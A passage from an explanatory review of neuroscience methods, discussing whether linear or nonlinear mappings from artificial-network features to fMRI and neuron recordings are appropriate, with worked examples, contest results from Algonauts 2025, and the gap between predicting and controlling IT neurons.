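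How flexible the mapping must be depends on how far apart the layers are. A mapping with one hidden layer can reproduce the next layer of a simple network exactly if its hidden layer is as wide as that layer and uses the same nonlinear function. It can then take a weighted sum of the result, just as a linear mapping from the next layer would. A mapping with two hidden layers can replace two layers of the network, and so on. A linear mapping can't replace any layers unless g is nearly linear over the stimuli in the experiment.

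The reverse is not always possible, because a late layer may have discarded information, such as the exact position of an edge, that no mapping can restore. With unlimited flexibility and data, a mapping from raw pixels would therefore predict IT at least as well as a mapping from any layer of any image network. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky trace this to the data-processing inequality, the information-theory theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Neuroscientists know the problem as "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify the object in a picture from retinal activity, but that wouldn't mean that the retina recognises objects.

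Real experiments are less extreme, because researchers fit the mapping on at most some tens of thousands of stimuli, while image networks often learn their layers from a million photographs or more. A flexible mapping fitted to the early layer will rarely find g, so it may shrink the difference between layers without erasing it. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, saw this when they mapped between copies of one image network trained from different random weights. A seven-layer mapping, trained on a million response patterns, separated different layers less well than stricter mappings did. But it matched the same layer across copies better than ridge regression, and it scored slightly higher than ridge regression on a measure that combines the two abilities. Extra flexibility therefore has a benefit as well as a drawback,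 even when the aim is to tell layers apart.

Researchers who compare feature sets need some limit on the mapping, but that doesn't mean the limit has to be linearity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe a range of options. At the strict extreme, the researcher allows no flexibility and expects the network to predict the geometry of the brain's responses as it stands. A less strict option is to give each unit, or even each layer, a single weight that applies to all the recorded responses. Linear regression is the most permissive option in this range because it allows any linear mixture of the network's units, though it is stricter than using a neural network as the mapping.

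Ivanova and colleagues would also allow nonlinear mappings in such comparisons, if researchers report each mapping's complexity along with its accuracy. If two feature sets predict equally well, the one that needs the simpler mapping may be the better match to the brain. When accuracy differs, researchers still have to weigh it against complexity. Linear regression may not be a neutral way to compare models either. According to *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, researchers who select networks by their linear scores have mostly rediscovered general properties of linear regression.

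### Single weights and whole spaces

Researchers most clearly need a linear mapping when they want to interpret individual weights. They choose named features, such as "face" or "vertical line", and treat each weight as that feature's contribution to a voxel's response. Linearity alone isn't enough, because correlated features and penalties on the weights make the weights hard to interpret. A sparse mapping is also better than a dense one, because a description with few features is easier to understand. The feature names may also be inadequate. Ivanova and colleagues point to neurons known as face-responsive that respond more strongly to certain images generated by a neural network than to natural images of faces.

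Features from a network layer usually have no names, so many researchers interpret the whole set at once. They ask whether the network's representational space, in which each stimulus is a point and each feature a dimension, corresponds to the brain's. The mapping is then part of the hypothesis. Researchers have found that image networks and the ventral stream match up to a linear transformation, and they infer that similar constraints shaped both. A different hypothesis would call for a different mapping. For example, comparing how many dimensions each system needs to describe activity that lies on a curved surface is inherently nonlinear.

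A linear mapping keeps straight lines straight but can change distances and angles. Suppose picture A has the features (0, 0), B has (1, 0) and C has (0, 1), so that B and C are equally far from A. A linear mapping that multiplies the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.1 puts B a hundred times as far from A as C is. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) uses ridge regression because linear mappings maintain the geometry of the representations, which is only partly right. A researcher whose hypothesis concerns the distances between stimuli should allow only rotations and uniform scaling, or use a method such as RSA that compares distances directly.

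### Does a linear decoder resemble a downstream neuron?

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes two views of decoding. In the first, a decoder is a tool for detecting a statistical relation between neural activity and a stimulus, so a complex decoder is fine if the researcher guards against overfitting. In the second, a decoder is a model of how the brain extracts the information. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) describes the second view with a small circuit. If each row of the table X holds a group of neurons' responses to one stimulus, then X*w* plus noise is the firing rate of a neuron that receives their output through connections of strengths *w*.

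Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that linear decoding can show whether a brain area holds information explicitly, meaning in a format that a single downstream neuron could use. Any two photographs produce different patterns in the retina, so a linear decoder can learn to tell one photograph of a cat from one of a dog. But the retina's patterns for cats in general overlap in a complicated way with its patterns for dogs, so no weighted sum of retinal activity will sort new photographs correctly. If a linear decoder can sort new photographs from the activity of a later area, that area holds the category explicitly. A flexible nonlinear decoder might succeed with activity from either area, so its success would reveal less about the format.

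Ivanova and colleagues raise several objections to the best-known biological argument for linear mappings, the first being that it applies only to decoding. A decoder takes in neural activity, as a downstream neuron does. Most brain scores, however, come from encoding models, which take in the features of an artificial network, and no neuron receives those. One could treat the network layer as a stand-in for the area that feeds into the recorded one, but researchers usually claim that the layer corresponds to the recorded area itself. The argument therefore gives little support to the scores that most papers report.

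Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that the brain processes stimuli in order to act, whereas many decoders work in the opposite direction and reconstruct the stimulus. In their view, a decoder can serve as a model of brain computation if it predicts behaviour, such as the animal's judgement of what it saw.

Another objection is that a decoder for whole-head recordings, such as EEG or MEG, may combine signals from all over the brain. No single area receives all of those signals, so only the experimenter reads the combination.

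Linear decoding also differs from how a real neuron reads out a population. A neuron probably receives input from only a small part of the population, so a decoder that can weight every recorded neuron is too permissive. The neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, can also combine those inputs nonlinearly, which a linear decoder can't do. With recordings of single neurons, a penalty that leaves only a few non-zero weights could limit the decoder to a few neurons. With fMRI it doesn't, because each voxel mixes the signals of a great many neurons, and a decoder that uses few voxels still draws on all of them.

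### Orientation signals in V1

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) accept in *Decoding the Brain* that linear decoders are biologically plausible, but object that they are "informationally greedy" because they exploit any difference between conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Their main example is orientation in V1, where neuroscientists know a good deal about the neural code.

V1 neurons that prefer the same orientation are grouped in columns. In humans these are about 0.7 to 0.8 mm wide, according to *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, while a typical fMRI voxel is 2 mm on each side. A voxel therefore averages over columns with different preferences, so most of the orientation signal should cancel out. Linear decoders can still identify the orientation of a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) from V1 voxels.

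A linear decoder can tell two orientations apart even when each voxel has only a very weak bias toward one of them. Suppose a voxel's average responses to the two orientations differ by only a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. A decoder that uses this voxel alone will be right about 54 per cent of the time. A decoder that uses the best weighted sum of 100 such voxels, with independent noise, will be right about 84 per cent of the time. In practice, correlated noise and imperfect weights usually reduce the gain.

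Researchers disagree about where the biases come from. Voxels may sample the columns unevenly and so retain a slight preference. V1 may also have a coarser bias, for instance towards lines that point to the centre of gaze. Or the signal may arise at the edge of the picture, where the stripes end. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* tested the last possibility by shrinking the voxels from 2 mm to 0.9 mm. Smaller voxels mix fewer columns, so a column signal should have become stronger, while an edge effect should have stayed the same. The paper found no sign of a column signal at either size and concluded that the edge effect dominates for voxels of 1 mm or more.

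However, Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) found in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* that decoding doesn't depend on a preference map spanning all of V1. The study with natural scenes found reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning without gratings, which makes it harder to dismiss the coarse signal as an artefact of how experimenters frame a grating. The example therefore supports the claim that successful decoding leaves the source of the signal unknown, but it doesn't prove that the signal is useless to the brain.

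Decoding accuracy can also be a poor guide to what an area specialises in. Ritchie and colleagues cite a study in which decoding accuracy was 86 per cent in V1 but only 65 per cent in V5/MT+, an area specialised for visual motion. Researchers who scanned macaques couldn't decode face identity from the front-most face-selective patches, although single-neuron recordings show that these patches represent it strongly.

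*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* distinguishes "potential" information, which an experimenter can decode, from "actual" information, which the cortex uses. One way to look for actual information is to check whether decoding works better when the participant performs better. In a shape-discrimination task, researchers could decode the shape's category from an object-selective area on correct trials but not on incorrect ones, while correctness made no difference to decoding in earlier visual areas. Ritchie and colleagues consider such links to behaviour valuable but not conclusive, because an area can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses.

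### The blood response

For the goal of modelling the measurement, the mapping has to reflect how the recorded signal arises. After a short burst of neural activity, the fMRI signal rises over several seconds, falls, and often dips below its starting level. This curve is the haemodynamic response function. The traditional method assumes that it has a fixed shape, spreads each feature out over time accordingly, and fits a linear mapping to the result. But the shape differs between people and between brain regions. Delayed copies of each feature avoid the assumption at a cost in weights, so Ivanova and colleagues prefer a formula for the curve with a few adjustable numbers. The predicted signal at time *t* is then

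Σⱼ wⱼ Σ_d h(d; θ) xⱼ(t − d)

where xⱼ is feature *j*, wⱼ its weight, *d* the delay, *h* the curve, and θ the numbers that set its shape, such as the time of its peak. With the 7,168 features that Antonello and colleagues took from their 30-billion-parameter model, a shared curve with three adjustable numbers needs 7,171 fitted numbers per voxel instead of 28,672.

Ivanova and colleagues present this as a case where a constrained set of nonlinear mappings is better than an unconstrained set of linear ones. The constrained set is simpler, as they say, but the prediction is nonlinear only in θ. Once θ is fixed, the prediction is still a weighted sum of delayed features, with weights wⱼh(d; θ). If both methods use the same delays, the linear set contains every mapping in the constrained set. The constrained set leaves out mappings that give different features differently shaped responses in the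 same voxel. Leaving these out is sensible if the shape comes from the blood supply.

The blood response also has a true nonlinearity. When two stimuli follow each other closely, the response to the pair is often smaller than the sum of the responses to each alone. If the neurons respond fully to both stimuli, a linear mapping from features that match the neurons would predict too large a response to the pair. Features that shrink for the second stimulus would predict better, even though the neurons' response does not shrink. Ivanova and colleagues warn that linear mappings can favour features that mimic the measurement over features that match the neural activity in this way. A mapping with a built-in saturation step of known form would avoid this, while still being far too limited to turn an early layer of a network into a late one.

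### The case for staying linear

The best defence of linear encoding is that the network is the hypothesis being tested, so the mapping shouldn't add nonlinear computation. If it does, the score partly reflects computation that the network didn't do. A linear mapping avoids this problem, and the argument doesn't depend on readout. Some selecting and averaging is still necessary, because electrodes record a sample of neurons and voxels average over many of them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas interpret the fitted linear model as capturing this sampling and averaging. Taken literally, their interpretation would justify an even stricter mapping, since an average has no negative weights and ridge regression allows them.

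Another advantage of linear mappings is that applying two in sequence gives another linear mapping. So if one representation perfectly predicts a second through a linear mapping, and the second perfectly predicts a third in the same way, then the first also perfectly predicts the third through a linear mapping. Many alternatives lack this property. Two quadratic mappings combine into a function of degree four, and two networks with one hidden layer each combine into a network with two. This is a reason to prefer linear mappings to slightly more flexible ones, but not to stricter ones such as permutations and rotations, which have the same property.

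Some evidence suggests that linear decoders lose little accuracy relative to nonlinear ones. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) compares linear and nonlinear decoders trained to identify the type of trial from the activity of individual brain regions. Accuracy stopped improving at ten dimensions or fewer, and with three dimensions the linear decoders did slightly better, probably because the nonlinear ones overfitted. The result concerns a single variable and doesn't show how downstream neurons read the activity, but it makes linear readout a reasonable first assumption for information of this kind. For artificial networks, Sutter and colleagues similarly suggest linear mappings where there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly, and otherwise a case-by-case trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

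### Does naming the goal settle the dispute?

Because the right mapping depends on the research goal, a clinician who predicts dementia and a theorist who ranks models of IT can use different mappings without disagreeing. But many studies use one score for several goals. Ivanova and colleagues cite Brain-Score and the 2014 study of V4 and IT by Yamins and colleagues both as comparisons of feature sets and as evidence that networks and the ventral stream match up to a linear transformation. If such a study also presents its score as the share of the brain's activity that the network explains, there may be no single mapping that is right for all three uses.

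Readers have also taken the paper as support for the linear default it questions. *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023), a survey, excludes studies with nonlinear mappings and cites Ivanova and colleagues for the claims that linear mappings are more interpretable and more biologically plausible. Ivanova and colleagues listed those claims to dispute them as general rules. The survey does repeat their advice to estimate a mapping's complexity. Its own goal would have been a better reason for the exclusion, because a restricted mapping makes sense for assessing whether language models and brains have the same structure.

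Researchers who agree on the goal may still need to choose a mapping. Two researchers who both want to compare feature sets can disagree about whether to allow linear mixing, only a single weight per layer, or a mild nonlinearity. If they want to test whether two spaces correspond, they still have to decide which kind of correspondence matters. Using the framework requires them to state such choices, which is useful, but it doesn't determine which choices are right.

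Thobani and colleagues deny that the goals conflict as much as this suggests. They want to use the strictest set of mappings that predicts one individual's brain responses from another's as accurately as possible, and they argue that such mappings both predict well and distinguish different mechanisms. If they are right, researchers who study mechanisms don't have to choose between accuracy and fair comparison, and data from several brains could settle the choice of mapping. The proposal doesn't apply to clinicians, who don't need to know whether a mapping would also work between two healthy brains. The human evidence is also limited. In fMRI data from people viewing pictures, ridge regression did best at both predicting responses and distinguishing mechanisms, but 1,000 response patterns were too few to test a very flexible mapping against it.

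## What do nonlinear mappings add?

The fairest test of what a nonlinear mapping adds is to compare it with a linear one on the same features and recordings. Han and colleagues did this with the story-listening data that Antonello and colleagues had used. They took features from LLaMA, a language model given the words, and Whisper, a speech-recognition network given the sound. They compared ridge regression with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 256 units.

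The two mappings differ in more than nonlinearity. Ridge regression fits separate weights for each of some 80,000 voxels, about 1.3 billion in total for the LLaMA features. The small network has only roughly 4 million weights because it computes every prediction from the same 256 hidden units and predicts only 512 principal components of the fMRI data, which the researchers then convert back into voxels. Any advantage it has over ridge regression might therefore come from its smaller size.

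Han and colleagues therefore trained a control, the same network without its nonlinear activation functions. This control is a linear mapping that must pass through 256 dimensions. The table gives the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses, in per cent, averaged over voxels.

| Features | Ridge regression | Network without activations | Network with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
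| LLaMA (words) | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Whisper (sound) | 2.77 | 2.89 | 3.01 |
| Both | 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.29 |

The paper's headline gain of 17.2 per cent compares the bottom right figure with the top left one. Most of that gain comes from adding Whisper, which improves ridge regression by 12 per cent on its own. With the same features, the activation functions add between 3 and 5 per cent over the control. That range may still slightly overstate the effect of nonlinearity, because the control also lacks dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and batch normalisation (rescaling each unit's output), and both can improve a fit without making the mapping nonlinear.

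The gain also depended on keeping the network small. When the network predicted all the voxels directly, it did worse than ridge regression (3.36 against 3.66, both using LLaMA features). Han and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they also saw when they added hidden layers or tried larger types of network.

In another variant, words and sound went through separate hidden layers, and the network could only add their outputs. This variant scored 4.18, so more than half of the gain from 4.10 to 4.29 came from nonlinear combinations of words and sound.

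After normalisation by the noise ceiling, the best mapping reached 34.3 per cent. This figure is a ratio of correlations, although Han and colleagues describe it as the share of explainable variance. Squaring it gives a share of about 12 per cent, though averaging the squares over voxels would give a somewhat higher number.

### Pictures, and how curved the mapping is

In *Jacobian-Based Interpretation of Nonlinear Neural Encoding Model*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found almost no difference in accuracy between linear and nonlinear mappings for fMRI responses to pictures. Their features came from the final layer of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and they fitted the mappings to responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset, using 8,000 images per person. Both mappings had four layers, but only the nonlinear one had activation functions between them. In the participant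 they report in most detail, the two mappings predicted the same voxels well. The correlation between their R² values across voxels was at least 0.82 in each of ten visual areas, and lowest in V1. A correlation would miss an advantage that was equal in every voxel, but Gao and colleagues also call the difference in accuracy marginal. For many voxels, both mappings came close to the noise ceiling, so the nonlinear mapping had little room to do better.

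They attribute the tie to the features. CLIP has already transformed the picture nonlinearly many times, so a weighted sum of its outputs is still a highly nonlinear function of the pixels. The result therefore suggests that CLIP already computes most of the nonlinear transformations needed to predict these voxels, not that visual cortex responds linearly to pictures.

Two mappings can predict equally well even if one is strongly curved, so Gao and colleagues also examined the nonlinear mapping itself. For each test image, they calculated how much each voxel's predicted response would change if each of CLIP's 768 features rose slightly. These slopes make up the Jacobian matrix. In a linear mapping, the slopes are the weights, which are the same for every image. If a prediction is x², the slope is 2x and changes from image to image. To compute their index, they averaged the slopes over all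 images, added up each image's absolute differences from that average, and took the standard deviation of these sums across images.

The index was lowest in V1, higher in V2 to V4, and highest in areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies or places. This matches the usual view that processing becomes more complex along the visual hierarchy, but a low index doesn't prove that a mapping is nearly linear. If a prediction is the absolute value of x, and x is symmetric about zero, the slope is −1 for half the images and 1 for the other half. The average slope is 0 and every image differs from it by exactly 1, so the standard deviation of these differences is zero, as it would be for a linear mapping. Such exact cancellation is unlikely with 768 features.

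The index also doubles if all the predictions double, so an area with larger predicted responses can look more nonlinear. Gao and colleagues argue from derivations and tests that this has little effect in their data. They acknowledge that the index describes the whole path from features to fMRI signal, including the blood response, so it can't isolate what the neurons do.

### Does averaging hide the nonlinearity?

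In decoding, linear mappings have done even better. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* tests decoders that predict a stimulus's features from fMRI and then pick the candidate stimulus whose features are most similar. Two of the decoders were trained with a contrastive objective, which rewards a prediction for being closer to the right stimulus than to the others in the same batch. The table shows the percentage of first choices that were correct for each decoder.

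| Stimuli | Candidates | Ridge regression | Linear, contrastive | Nonlinear, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | about 980 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 20.9 |
| Sentences | 250 | 29.1 | 42.0 | 38.2 |
| Music | 60 | 22.7 | 33.1 | 25.4 |

In every row, the two linear decoders differ more from each other than the two contrastive decoders do. The paper attributes this to the training objective. The contrastive objective suits the test because it trains a decoder to tell candidates apart, whereas ridge regression only minimises squared error. But the contrastive decoders were also trained on data pooled from several people. When the researchers trained a linear contrastive decoder on each person separately, it scored 18.8 per cent for pictures, so pooling accounts for more of the improvement over ridge regression there than the objective does, though the objective mattered more for sentences.

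To explain why nonlinearity didn't help, the paper cites *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models* (Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues, 2023), which compared models of how brain activity changes over time in people at rest. Linear models often predicted this activity better than nonlinear ones. An earlier version, *Is the brain macroscopically linear?* (2020), examines averaging over space, averaging over time, noise, and too few samples as possible causes.

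A simple example shows how averaging can have this effect. Suppose every neuron in a voxel has a strongly nonlinear response: it is silent until its input reaches a threshold, then fires at a fixed rate. If the thresholds are spread evenly over the range of the input, the number of active neurons rises in proportion to the input, so the voxel's average does too. But if all the neurons have the same threshold, the average jumps at that threshold. Averaging therefore removes only nonlinearities that differ from neuron to neuron. *Is the brain macroscopically linear?* reports that averaging has a weaker linearising effect when neurons are more strongly correlated. A film or a story drives many neurons together, so the effect may be weaker there than at rest, and the paper acknowledges that some experimental conditions might reveal nonlinear dynamics.

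If noise or a shortage of data is masking a nonlinearity, longer recordings should eventually reveal it. But if averaging has made the signal linear, a nonlinear mapping won't improve on a linear one, however long the recording.

Some researchers dispute that averaging removes the nonlinearity. *The influence of nonlinear resonance on human cortical oscillations* tests whether brain rhythms at two frequencies are locked to a third at their sum, a sign of quadratic interaction. It reports significant effects in 81.6 per cent of EEG channels and 67.9 per cent of channels recorded inside the skull. The EEG figure probably overstates how widespread the sources are, because the skull and scalp spread each source's signal over many electrodes. In the paper's simulation, 94.7 per cent of scalp channels showed the effect, but only 30.9 per cent of channels inside the skull did. A significant effect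 can also be too small to improve predictions much. Electrical recordings also don't involve the slow blood response that smooths fMRI.

The other challenge comes from fMRI itself. A stable linear system left alone always settles into one state, so a linear model has to treat resting activity as noise around that state. In *Dynamical models reveal anatomically reliable attractor landscapes embedded in resting-state brain networks*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) fitted nonlinear models with hundreds of connected units to individual people's scans. They conclude that resting brain activity tends towards a richer set of patterns than a single state.

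This dispute is only indirectly relevant to brain scores. It concerns how one moment of brain activity leads to the next, whereas a brain score depends on how network features relate to the response. The CLIP result shows that this relation can be nearly linear even when the path from picture to response is nonlinear.

### The linear entry in Algonauts 2025

Algonauts 2025, a contest to predict brain responses, showed how much the method of fitting a linear mapping matters. The organisers released about 65 hours of fMRI from each of four people watching the series *Friends* and several films. Teams predicted the responses of 1,000 brain regions to six new films, including a cartoon and a silent Charlie Chaplin film. The score was the average correlation between predicted and measured responses, without normalisation.

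| Place | Mapping | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transformer | 0.2146 |
| 2 | Transformer | 0.2096 |
| 3 | Recurrent network | 0.2094 |
| 4 | Linear, trained by gradient descent | 0.2085 |
| 10 | Mostly ridge regression | 0.1496 |

The winners, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (*TRIBE*, 2025), think networks and brains are probably not linearly equivalent, and they see ridge regression as a limitation of earlier work. Their transformer, a type of network that combines information from different moments, beat the linear entry by about 3 per cent. But they averaged the predictions of 1,000 trained models, while the linear team averaged only five for each region.

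*Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes the linear entry, which reduces the features of each of five networks to a few hundred numbers per scan, takes a weighted sum over 45 scans (67 seconds), adds the results and predicts all regions from the total. Since each step is linear, one large regression on delayed features could express the same mapping. An average of 20 models per region, which the team finished after the deadline, scored 0.2117 and would have taken second place.

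*Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (Scotti and Tripathy, 2025) concludes that the choice of architecture hardly mattered and that averaging over models decided the ranking. Scotti and Tripathy were on the linear team and so had some interest in this conclusion, but the scores support it fairly well.

Scholz, Bagga and colleagues (2025), the tenth-placed team, infer in *Stacked Regression using Off-the-shelf, Stimulus-tuned and Fine-tuned Neural Networks* that ridge regression may underestimate how well networks can predict the brain. The gap between 0.15 and 0.21 isn't a clean measure of this, because the two teams used different features. Both teams tested one network, InternVL3-8B, on the sixth season of *Friends*, which allows a closer comparison. Scholz and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.195 with ridge regression, and Torrico Villanueva and colleagues reached 0.275, though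 the teams used different layers and prepared the inputs differently.

In the linear team's own experiments on the same season, their mapping scored 0.200 without the sum over time, 0.282 with a window of nine scans and 0.304 with a window of 45. Fitting the four people together instead of separately raised the score from 0.294 to 0.304. Ridge pipelines often use a short window and fit each person separately. Scholz and colleagues, for instance, used at most three scans. Much of the advantage may therefore come from these choices rather than from gradient descent itself.

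The time window also complicates the evidence for nonlinearity. When d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the transformer from their model, its score fell from 0.31 to 0.23. But the transformer was also the part that combined information from different moments, and the linear team's score fell even more when they removed a purely linear sum over time.

The strongest evidence for a nonlinear mapping comes from a larger successor trained on several datasets, described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced its transformer with a linear filter, kept the same features and trained both versions by gradient descent. The transformer did significantly better on every dataset. But the linear filter covered only nine scans, while the transformer received 100 seconds of features. The longer window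 may explain some of the difference, since in the Algonauts data a longer window alone raised a linear mapping's score by 8 per cent. The paper also reports two- to fourfold improvements for new participants, but these compare a transformer already trained on other people with a linear mapping trained from scratch.

### What a nonlinear gain could mean

Researchers who want to learn about the network, and not only predict responses, need to know why a nonlinear mapping predicts better than a linear one. The first explanation to rule out is a poor linear fit. The control is to remove only the activation functions from the nonlinear mapping. Both versions need the same time window, participants, dropout and number of averaged models, and each needs its own tuning. If the linear version then predicts equally well, the original gain did not come from nonlinearity. Adding ridge regression on the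 same delayed features would show whether gradient descent had fitted the linear version badly.

Any remaining gain could still come from the measurement, because a nonlinear mapping can learn how the blood response saturates when stimuli follow each other closely. To check, researchers can add a saturation step to the linear mapping or present the stimuli further apart in time. If the gain disappears, the blood response was probably the cause. They can also record spikes for the same stimuli, although spikes have their own simple nonlinearity because a firing rate can't fall below zero.

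Alternatively, the network may compute what the neurons respond to, but the chosen layer may hold it in a format that a weighted sum can't use. For example, a neuron might respond with a² + b² when the layer holds only a and b. If a later layer contains the squares, a linear mapping from all the layers together will predict the neuron's response as well as the nonlinear mapping does, and the researcher will know that the network computes the squares itself.

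If no layer closes the gap, the mapping probably computes something that the network doesn't. The gain from combining words and sound in the story study may come from such a computation, because LLaMA never receives the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the five networks in the linear Algonauts entry, processes both words and sound, so a linear mapping from its features could show whether an existing network already computes the combination. Researchers can also fit the same nonlinear mapping to an untrained copy of the network. If the gain is as large there, it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

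These controls can't sharply separate changing a format from computing something new, because squaring two features and adding them could count as either. Researchers have to decide beforehand which transformations to accept as changes of format, and allow the mapping only those.

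## Do the fitted weights show which features neurons use?

A mapping can predict a neuron's new responses almost perfectly even if its weights are badly wrong, so the weights may not show which features the neuron responds to. The linear score depends only on the weighted sum of the features, and very different weights can give nearly the same sum for every stimulus in an experiment.

### Correlated features and the ridge prior

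Suppose a neuron's response equals feature a, and feature b has no effect on it. Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, as it might be for "face" and "hair" in photographs of people. With 1,000 noiseless training stimuli and α set to 100, ridge regression assigns a weight of 0.725 to a and 0.225 to b. The predictions still correlate at 0.99 with the responses, but anyone who trusted the weights would conclude that b matters almost a third as much as a.

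The penalty causes this error. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that ridge regression amounts to assuming in advance that the weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with the same variance for every feature. (α is then the variance of the noise divided by the variance of this distribution.) When two features are highly correlated, weights of ½ and ½ predict nearly the same responses as weights of 1 and 0. The equal weights are more probable under this assumption, so the regression spreads the weight over both features. Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute values of the weights, tends to concentrate the weight on fewer features. If two predictors are about equally good, it may arbitrarily keep one and drop the other.

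Dropping the penalty would give the right answer here only because the example has no noise. With noisy responses, a correlation of 0.9 between the features makes the variance of each unpenalised weight more than five times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

Weights can also mislead when the model is missing a relevant feature. In an example from Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a voxel responds only to faces, but the model has no feature for faces. The regression can then give large weights to other features if together they indicate the contexts in which faces appear.

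### Encoding weights and decoding weights

In decoding, the voxels are the predictors, and they share noise. Suppose voxel 1 records a signal from the stimulus plus some noise, and voxel 2 records only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts voxel 2 from voxel 1, which leaves only the signal. Voxel 2 therefore gets a weight of −1 although it contains no information about the stimulus. An encoding model of the same data predicts each voxel separately from the stimulus and, with enough data, correctly gives voxel 2 a weight near zero.

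Encoding weights avoid this problem because the noise in one voxel does not affect another voxel's regression. But in encoding the predictors are the features, which are correlated across stimuli. An experimenter can choose stimuli that separate a few named features, such as faces and hair, but can hardly do this for thousands of units in a network layer.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas therefore advise researchers to interpret a model's accuracy and not its weights. Researchers can follow this advice and still study particular features by measuring their unique variance, which is the drop in R² after removing those features and refitting the mapping. In the example with a and b, removing b does not lower the R² of an unpenalised fit, so b's unique variance is correctly zero. Removing a lowers R² only from 1 to 0.81, because b is a good substitute. The unique variance of a is therefore only 0.19,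 and the other 0.81 counts as shared, even though a alone determines the response.

Correlations on this scale are common. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) fits ridge regressions from about 6,700 semantic features of a language model to brain responses to stories. Those features are so correlated that their effective dimensionality is only about 1,200. The paper reports shared variance of about 22 per cent, which this method cannot assign to any one set of features.

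### Why a good predictor can fail to control a neuron

A stricter test of the weights is to use them to generate images. A program changes an image's pixels step by step to raise the model's predicted response, and the experimenter then shows the resulting image to the animal. If the model has captured what the neuron responds to, the neuron should fire as predicted.

Some models that predict neurons well fail this test. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on linear regression. The predicted response to an image is w·x, where *w* is the weights and *x* is the image's features, so an error in a weight affects predictions only to the extent that its feature varies across images. Making an image to drive the neuron means changing the features in the direction of *w*, so an error in a weight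 has its full effect even if its feature varies little across images.

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.0001, and a neuron's true weights on them are (1, 0), but the fitted weights are (1, 10). Across natural images, the error in the second weight adds only 10² × 0.0001 = 0.01 to the variance of the predictions, which still have a correlation of 0.995 with the true responses. But the fitted and true weight vectors are nearly at right angles, since the cosine of the angle between them is 1/√101, or about 0.1.

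The table shows two changes to an image, each of which should raise the response by 1 according to the fitted weights.

| Direction of the change | First feature | Second feature | Rise predicted by fitted weights | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the fitted weights (1, 10) | +0.0099 | +0.099 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| Along the true weights (1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first change produces only about one per cent of the predicted rise, which would be hard to distinguish from the neuron's ordinary variability. It also moves the second feature by ten standard deviations, so the image no longer resembles a natural one.

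A weight error of 10 is plausible. The typical error of an unpenalised weight is σ/√(nv), where σ² is the variance of the noise, *n* the number of stimuli and *v* the variance of the feature. With σ = 1 and 100 stimuli, that is 0.1 for the first feature and 10 for the second. Each error adds the same amount, 0.01, to the mean squared prediction error, so the test score doesn't show that the second weight is a hundred times less certain than the first.

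Ridge regression should help, because it shrinks weights most where features vary least. With α = 1 in this example, it would cut the second weight from 10 to about 0.1. But a network layer has thousands of directions with little variance, and small errors in their weights add up. With 5,000 such features, each with a wrong weight of 0.1, the cosine would be only 0.14, while the errors would add 0.005 to the variance of the predictions. Cross-validation may not prevent this, because it chooses α by prediction accuracy, which these errors barely affect.

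Wang and colleagues use the theory to explain three findings from experiments on macaques:

- Strong prediction doesn't guarantee control, for the reason in the example.
- Models that fail at control tend to add fine, high-frequency detail to images, and this detail drives neurons less effectively. Such detail varies little across natural images, so the regression estimates its weights poorly.
- Some models that can't drive neurons with their own images can still predict which images from other models will work. The second row of the table is such a case. The flawed weights predict the effect of the better image correctly, because that image leaves the second feature alone.

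The theory assumes that the neuron's true tuning lies mostly along directions in which natural images vary. If a neuron responds to a feature that rarely varies, a ridge penalty may remove a weight that should be large. Wang and colleagues also use random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers, to predict which directions will have the largest errors from the number of images and features and the noise.

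### Two networks with the same score

An overlapping group of researchers ran the experiments. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training uses images slightly altered to mislead the network, so that it learns to ignore such alterations. The researchers recorded from face-selective patches of IT in two macaques and fitted the mappings on 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well at many sites.

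For the five most reliable sites in each animal, the researchers then altered ten photographs in 11 graded steps each, from images that should suppress the site to images that should excite it. They used feature accentuation, which changes an existing image along the direction a model is sensitive to. The first macaque saw the altered images the next day. The table gives the average correlation between the intended and measured responses, with the standard deviation across sites.

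| | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First macaque | 0.47 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.06 |
| Second macaque | 0.31 ± 0.19 | 0.71 ± 0.12 |

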